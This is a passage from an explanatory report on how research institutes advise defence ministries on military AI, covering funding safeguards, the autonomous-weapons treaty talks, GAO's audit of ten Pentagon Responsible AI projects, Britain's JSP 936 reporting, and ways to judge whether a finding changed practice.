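Rules about donors don't solve this. The Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* forbids funders to dictate or veto content, but the department still withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum. The department said it objected to the forum's values, so a better funding policy probably wouldn't have helped. An institute could invite more critics of its usual views, which would give officials less reason to call it partisan and might improve its advice. Dropping an unwelcome finding to avoid looking partisan would be a mistake.

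Secrecy keeps advice from receiving criticism that might improve it. If an FFRDC's report is classified, an outside statistician can't redo the calculations, and the researchers may be unable to correct an official who misquotes them in public. A ministry can get some of the missing criticism by giving the same data to a second cleared team that answers to a different office. This costs more, and it helps legislators only if they can read both reports.

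### Working inside and campaigning outside

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have much less access to lose. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

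The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedural rules.

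Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. The campaign has therefore persuaded most governments, but not the ones whose weapons it most wants to limit.

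| | Work inside defence bodies | Treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Directive 3000.09, Britain's JSP 936 and others | None specific to autonomous weapons |
| Who must follow them | Mostly one ministry's staff | A binding treaty would cover every state that joined |
| What they prohibit | Very little; they mainly require reviews, tests and named officials | Campaigners want outright bans on some weapons |
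| What could undo them | A new minister or law | States could refuse to join, or withdraw |

Insiders have achieved more than campaigners so far, but they had an easier task. They asked ministries to adopt procedures they could accept, whereas campaigners asked military powers to give up weapons. The first US directive came out before the campaign's coalition launched, so the campaign cannot take credit for it. Pressure from the campaign may since have made the directive harder to abolish, although nobody has shown this.

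InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did that with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and come sooner, but it might not bind the countries that make the most advanced ones.

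Over the next two years, researchers can help diplomats without joining the campaign. Diplomats will have to decide what human control means, and the same experiments on operators that could make national policies testable would help them decide. Published experiments will be more useful to them than a classified study, because a researcher who works with secret data would have to leave it out.

### Safeguards and their costs

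Disclosing a donor's name often isn't enough. In 2023, a note that Open Philanthropy had paid for a report would not have told readers that Open Philanthropy's main funder owned part of Anthropic. A better note would give the amount, the dates and any stake the donor has in the decision the report addresses. Opponents will use this information, as Cruz did when he cited Open Philanthropy's web pages about its gifts to RAND, but an institute will look worse if it hides a donor and a journalist finds out.

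Researchers can agree publication rights with funders in advance. The USC Schaeffer Institute, which studies health policy, keeps the right to publish its findings. Brookings promises in its *Donor guidelines* to defend its scholars' work even if funders disagree with it. A defence contract also has to allow a security review, but it could limit the review to genuine secrets, set a deadline such as 60 days, and let the researchers state that officials removed something. The ministry may respond by withholding its best data or hiring someone who asks for fewer rights.

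The people who ran a trial could sign the results while others write the advice, following Starr's division of labour. This takes longer and needs more staff. The advice writers may also overlook a limitation that the testers know well, so the testers should check the recommendations for factual errors. A small think tank that can't afford two groups can at least publish the findings and recommendations as separate documents.

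When members of a panel disagree, the minority can explain its reasons in the same report. An official or supplier who dislikes the main conclusion will probably quote the dissent. Readers can judge the dissent better if the panel states how many members dissented and what evidence would change their minds.

Before starting work on the vehicle detector, a researcher could tell the ministry in writing that they will leave if it fields the system for use under netting after a failed trial, or claims their approval without mentioning the limits they set. It's best to decide this early, because after two years on a project each further compromise can look small. Withdrawing ends the researcher's influence, and secrecy rules may prevent them from explaining why they left. It can also be expensive. Anthropic kept to two stated limits and lost its defence business. A large company with other customers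 can survive that, but an institute that gets most of its income from one sponsor probably can't, so it would need other funding before it could credibly threaten to leave.

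## Checking whether a finding changed practice

A researcher deciding whether to stay with a ministry needs to know whether their work has changed anything. Public documents may not show this, because a strategy can cite a study without affecting any weapon, and a change that saves a friendly vehicle may never be made public.

### A ladder of results

The table sets out five results a finding can have, in rough order of difficulty. The examples use the Dutch finding about camouflaged vehicles.

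| Result | Example | Evidence needed | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | A policy paper mentions the study | A document or minute that names it | Published papers and some minutes, but few drafts |
| Adopted in a text | A directive requires trials against concealment new to the developer | Binding words that match the recommendation | Directives and statutes, but few internal memos |
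| Funded and staffed | Testers have the people and money for those trials | Filled posts and money spent | Budget totals; filled posts mainly through audits |
| Followed in programmes | Most detector programmes run the trials | Requirements and test records from a fair sample | Very little, except through audits |
| Shown to reduce failures | Crews misidentify fewer vehicles under netting | Errors and total uses, with a fair comparison | Almost nothing |

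A finding can skip some of these. Operators in the XVIII Airborne Corps switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, and Probasco doesn't mention any policy that required them to. Each result needs its own evidence, because a directive that requires trials doesn't show that anyone ran them.

Outsiders can't easily choose a military AI programme and check it. Other US agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier review of generative AI.

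### What GAO found in ten AI projects

The GAO report of 14 October 2026 is the fullest public check on Responsible AI. A Senate committee requested it in the report accompanying its fiscal 2025 defence bill. The request had no legal force, but it led to a two-year audit.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

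Four of the ten respondents said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six Responsible AI tenets. Their systems could still be safe, since a demanding accuracy requirement could protect soldiers even if nobody had linked it to a tenet. A requirement could also repeat a tenet's wording and still be too vague to test.

Seven of the ten respondents expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding, and three didn't know whether anyone would. The review's director told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so some of this uncertainty may be reasonable. The team would still do better to decide early, while it can write logging into the supplier's contract.

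Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The four teams that had identified none may not have looked very hard, so their projects are not necessarily safer.

All ten components had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on its classified systems. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms used in suppliers' proprietary models.

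GAO also found, from the CDAO's records in April 2026, that 29 of 64 tasks across the department were unfinished. This count gives every task equal weight, but naming an official to lead on Responsible AI, one of the first tasks that components finished, is much easier than building a way to test systems.

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three of them, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI. That is 126 uses per person, though other parts of the department are supposed to do most of the work.

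The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during that time that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to learn about other components' practices while setting up their own oversight. The CDAO said its staff had been busy with guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risks. Both are arguably Responsible AI work, but other offices had no forum in the meantime.

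### What ten cases can't show

GAO warned that its ten cases don't represent the department. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, finding that four in ten lacked aligned requirements would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for all projects. The auditors selected the cases, so the true figure could lie outside that range. A random sample of about 77 of the 378 reported uses would estimate the share to within about ten percentage points. Officials believed the real total was higher than 378, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the auditors would first need a more complete list.

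The survey also predates the report. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly or entirely while the council wasn't meeting, and ended about five months before Hegseth's AI strategy came out. The strategy therefore can't explain the answers. GAO could learn more about the strategy's effect by asking the same questions again.

The respondents described projects they had helped build, and the questions were mostly about process. The reported answers don't show whether projects that followed the tenets failed less often than the others.

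### When "resolved" doesn't mean fixed

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both in an email. But CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring, so it isn't clear what the department agreed to do about staff. The department had done neither by 22 October, and GAO has set no completion date.

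Auditors' public records can help outsiders follow such promises if they know what the labels mean. In a 2025 evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, the DoD Office of Inspector General calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to carry it out or proposed suitable action, and "closed" only after the inspector general has verified the correction.

A closed recommendation may have produced only a document. GAO recommended a regular process for deciding whether the department's AI strategy needed revision, and accepted March 2024 guidance that described a yearly review. The guidance met the recommendation, but it does not show whether the reviews took place.

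The records also show when a department has stopped replying. In August 2024 the US Department of Defense gave GAO a plan to label the jobs in its AI workforce by September 2026, and said it needed more money to do so. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further.

### Britain's report on itself

The UK Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers' report, published in October 2025, uses statements from organisations to measure how well they have prepared to manage AI. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they weren't yet using AI. All of them identified a shortage of suitably qualified staff as the most significant challenge.

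The report gives few other numbers. It has no count of AI systems, failed tests or incidents, so outsiders can't check its claim that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity.

Most of the checking seems to happen inside the ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires risk owners to judge whether the evidence about their risks is adequate. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. NOVA, a supplier, paraphrases the rules in its *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (2026) as requiring each organisation's board to send its yearly statement to the second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry. The ministry's report doesn't name an outside auditor who has examined the evidence behind these statements.

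The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel includes outsiders. However, the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel's December 2025 meeting was its first since February, and that members asked to meet more often.

The British report covers all 17 organisations, whereas GAO looked closely at only ten projects. GAO is more credible on bad news because it answers to Congress. Britain could gain some of that independence by asking the National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, to check a random sample of the statements against the test records behind them.

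### Tracing a contribution

Suppose a new directive requires trials against concealment that the developer hasn't seen. The Dutch team may have prompted the rule, or officials may have thought of it themselves. Social scientists investigate such questions by process tracing, which means listing the records each explanation should have left and then looking for them.

Dated drafts can show that a finding came too late to have caused a change, but publication dates can mislead. Britain published JSP 936 in November 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the ministry had issued it internally by that May, and that defence organisations were already nominating senior officers for AI ethics. A proposal for such posts published that summer would have come too late to be their source, even though it appeared before JSP 936 was published.

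The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's report on military decision-making came out in April 2025, so it can't have led to the senior posts either, but it could have influenced the ministry's later advice to appoint junior officers in units.

Matching text is better evidence that a study influenced a rule when the wording is unusual. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator starts by thinking there is a 20% chance of influence, then finds a distinctive phrase from the study in the rule. The investigator judges that such a match had a 60% chance of appearing if the study influenced the rule and a 5% chance if it didn't. The match is therefore 12 times as likely if the study influenced the rule, which raises the investigator's estimate to 75%. If the shared phrase were only "robust testing", the two chances might be 90% and 80%, and the estimate would rise only to 22%.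 A list of shared buzzwords is therefore weak evidence of influence.

A current British case shows how difficult it can be to check whether a finding changed practice. At the December 2025 meeting, while the ministry was considering an update to its Responsible AI policy, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented his paper on AI decision-support systems in targeting. He argued that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs.

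If the new policy includes such a rule, the minutes will prove that officials heard his argument first, but not that he caused the change, because panel members had called for ways to disagree with the machine earlier in the same meeting. JSP 936 already covered decision-support tools too, and advised teams to identify other sources of information when an AI system advises an operator. An investigator would therefore have to look for something in the new rule that otherwise appears only in Blanchard's paper.

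Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. It's best to ask a drafter what they were reading, and what they would have written without it, before mentioning the study. Otherwise the drafter may agree that the study was useful just to be polite. An investigator should also talk to someone who opposed the rule, who has less reason to flatter the researcher and may remember which argument was hardest to answer.

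The investigator then has to consider rival explanations, such as an accident or a change of minister. If a draft from before the accident already contains the clause, the accident may explain why officials acted when they did, but not where the wording came from. A new minister can also approve a clause that officials drafted under the previous one. RAND could fairly claim that its study of civilian casualties shaped the department's response to the Kabul strike, but it would be hard to show that the department would have done nothing without the study.

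### Signs that a finding has stopped halfway

If nobody is responsible for applying a principle, that is an early sign that it may not change practice. If a ministry says its AI must be reliable but nobody has to pay for a camouflage trial, each office can assume that another will run one. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

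A rule without a test, such as "Operators shall monitor the detector", can last for years because nobody can show that a programme has broken it. A better version would set how many outputs operators must check each week and the error rate at which they must stop using the detector. Researchers can often supply those numbers, but the rule may stay vague if they leave once it has been signed.

Other signs that practice hasn't changed are easy to miss because the office, council, tool or rule does exist. An office may have authorised posts that it doesn't expect to fill, or a council may have members but no duty to meet. A tool may be available on the public internet but not on the classified network where people work, as the Marine Corps reported. Officials may also waive a rule so often that few programmes follow it.

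A researcher can check whether a finding changed practice by asking who would notice if everyone stopped following the advice tomorrow. If nobody can name a person, report or failed test that would reveal the lapse, the finding has probably changed documents more than it has changed what people do.

### Why safety gains are hard to see

Even a ministry with complete records would struggle to measure some improvements. Suppose crews wrongly identify one vehicle in 1,000, and a new procedure halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, analysts would need about 47,000 identifications under each procedure. They would expect about 47 errors under the old procedure and 24 under the new one. While they collected this data, the enemy might change its camouflage or the supplier might update the software, and either change could hide the effect.

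Better reporting can also make a safer force look worse. If 100 errors occur and staff report 20% of them, the ministry records 20. If a reform then cuts errors to 60 but raises the reporting rate to 70%, the ministry records 42. A minister who saw only the recorded totals might cancel the reform. The incident programme in the House's fiscal 2027 defence bill could cause the same misunderstanding in its first years.

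Secrecy leaves outsiders with even less evidence. Incident reports may reveal where a unit was, what its sensors can see or how to fool them, so a ministry has good reasons to withhold many of them. It can also cite those reasons to hide an embarrassing mistake. Outsiders usually don't know how often a system was used, so they can't tell whether ten known errors are a poor record in 1,000 uses or a good one in a million. The cuts at DOT&E have also left fewer independent officials who could see the secret figures and tell Congress whether they are improving.

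Successes are even harder to detect. If an analyst notices that a supposed barracks is now a school and removes it from a target list, there is no incident to investigate. The ministry would know whether a new procedure led to the correction only if it had recorded the correction and the reason for it at the time.

Planting errors avoids part of this problem because testers know how many there are to catch. Suppose crews catch 40 of 59 planted errors before a change in training, and similar crews catch 52 of 59 afterwards. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. If one in every 50 identifications contained a planted error, each round would need about 2,950 identifications rather than 47,000. The ministry could let a cleared auditor check the records and publish only whether the catch rate had risen, which would give an enemy little to use. But the result would apply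 only to the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant, and crews who suspect a test may be more careful than usual.
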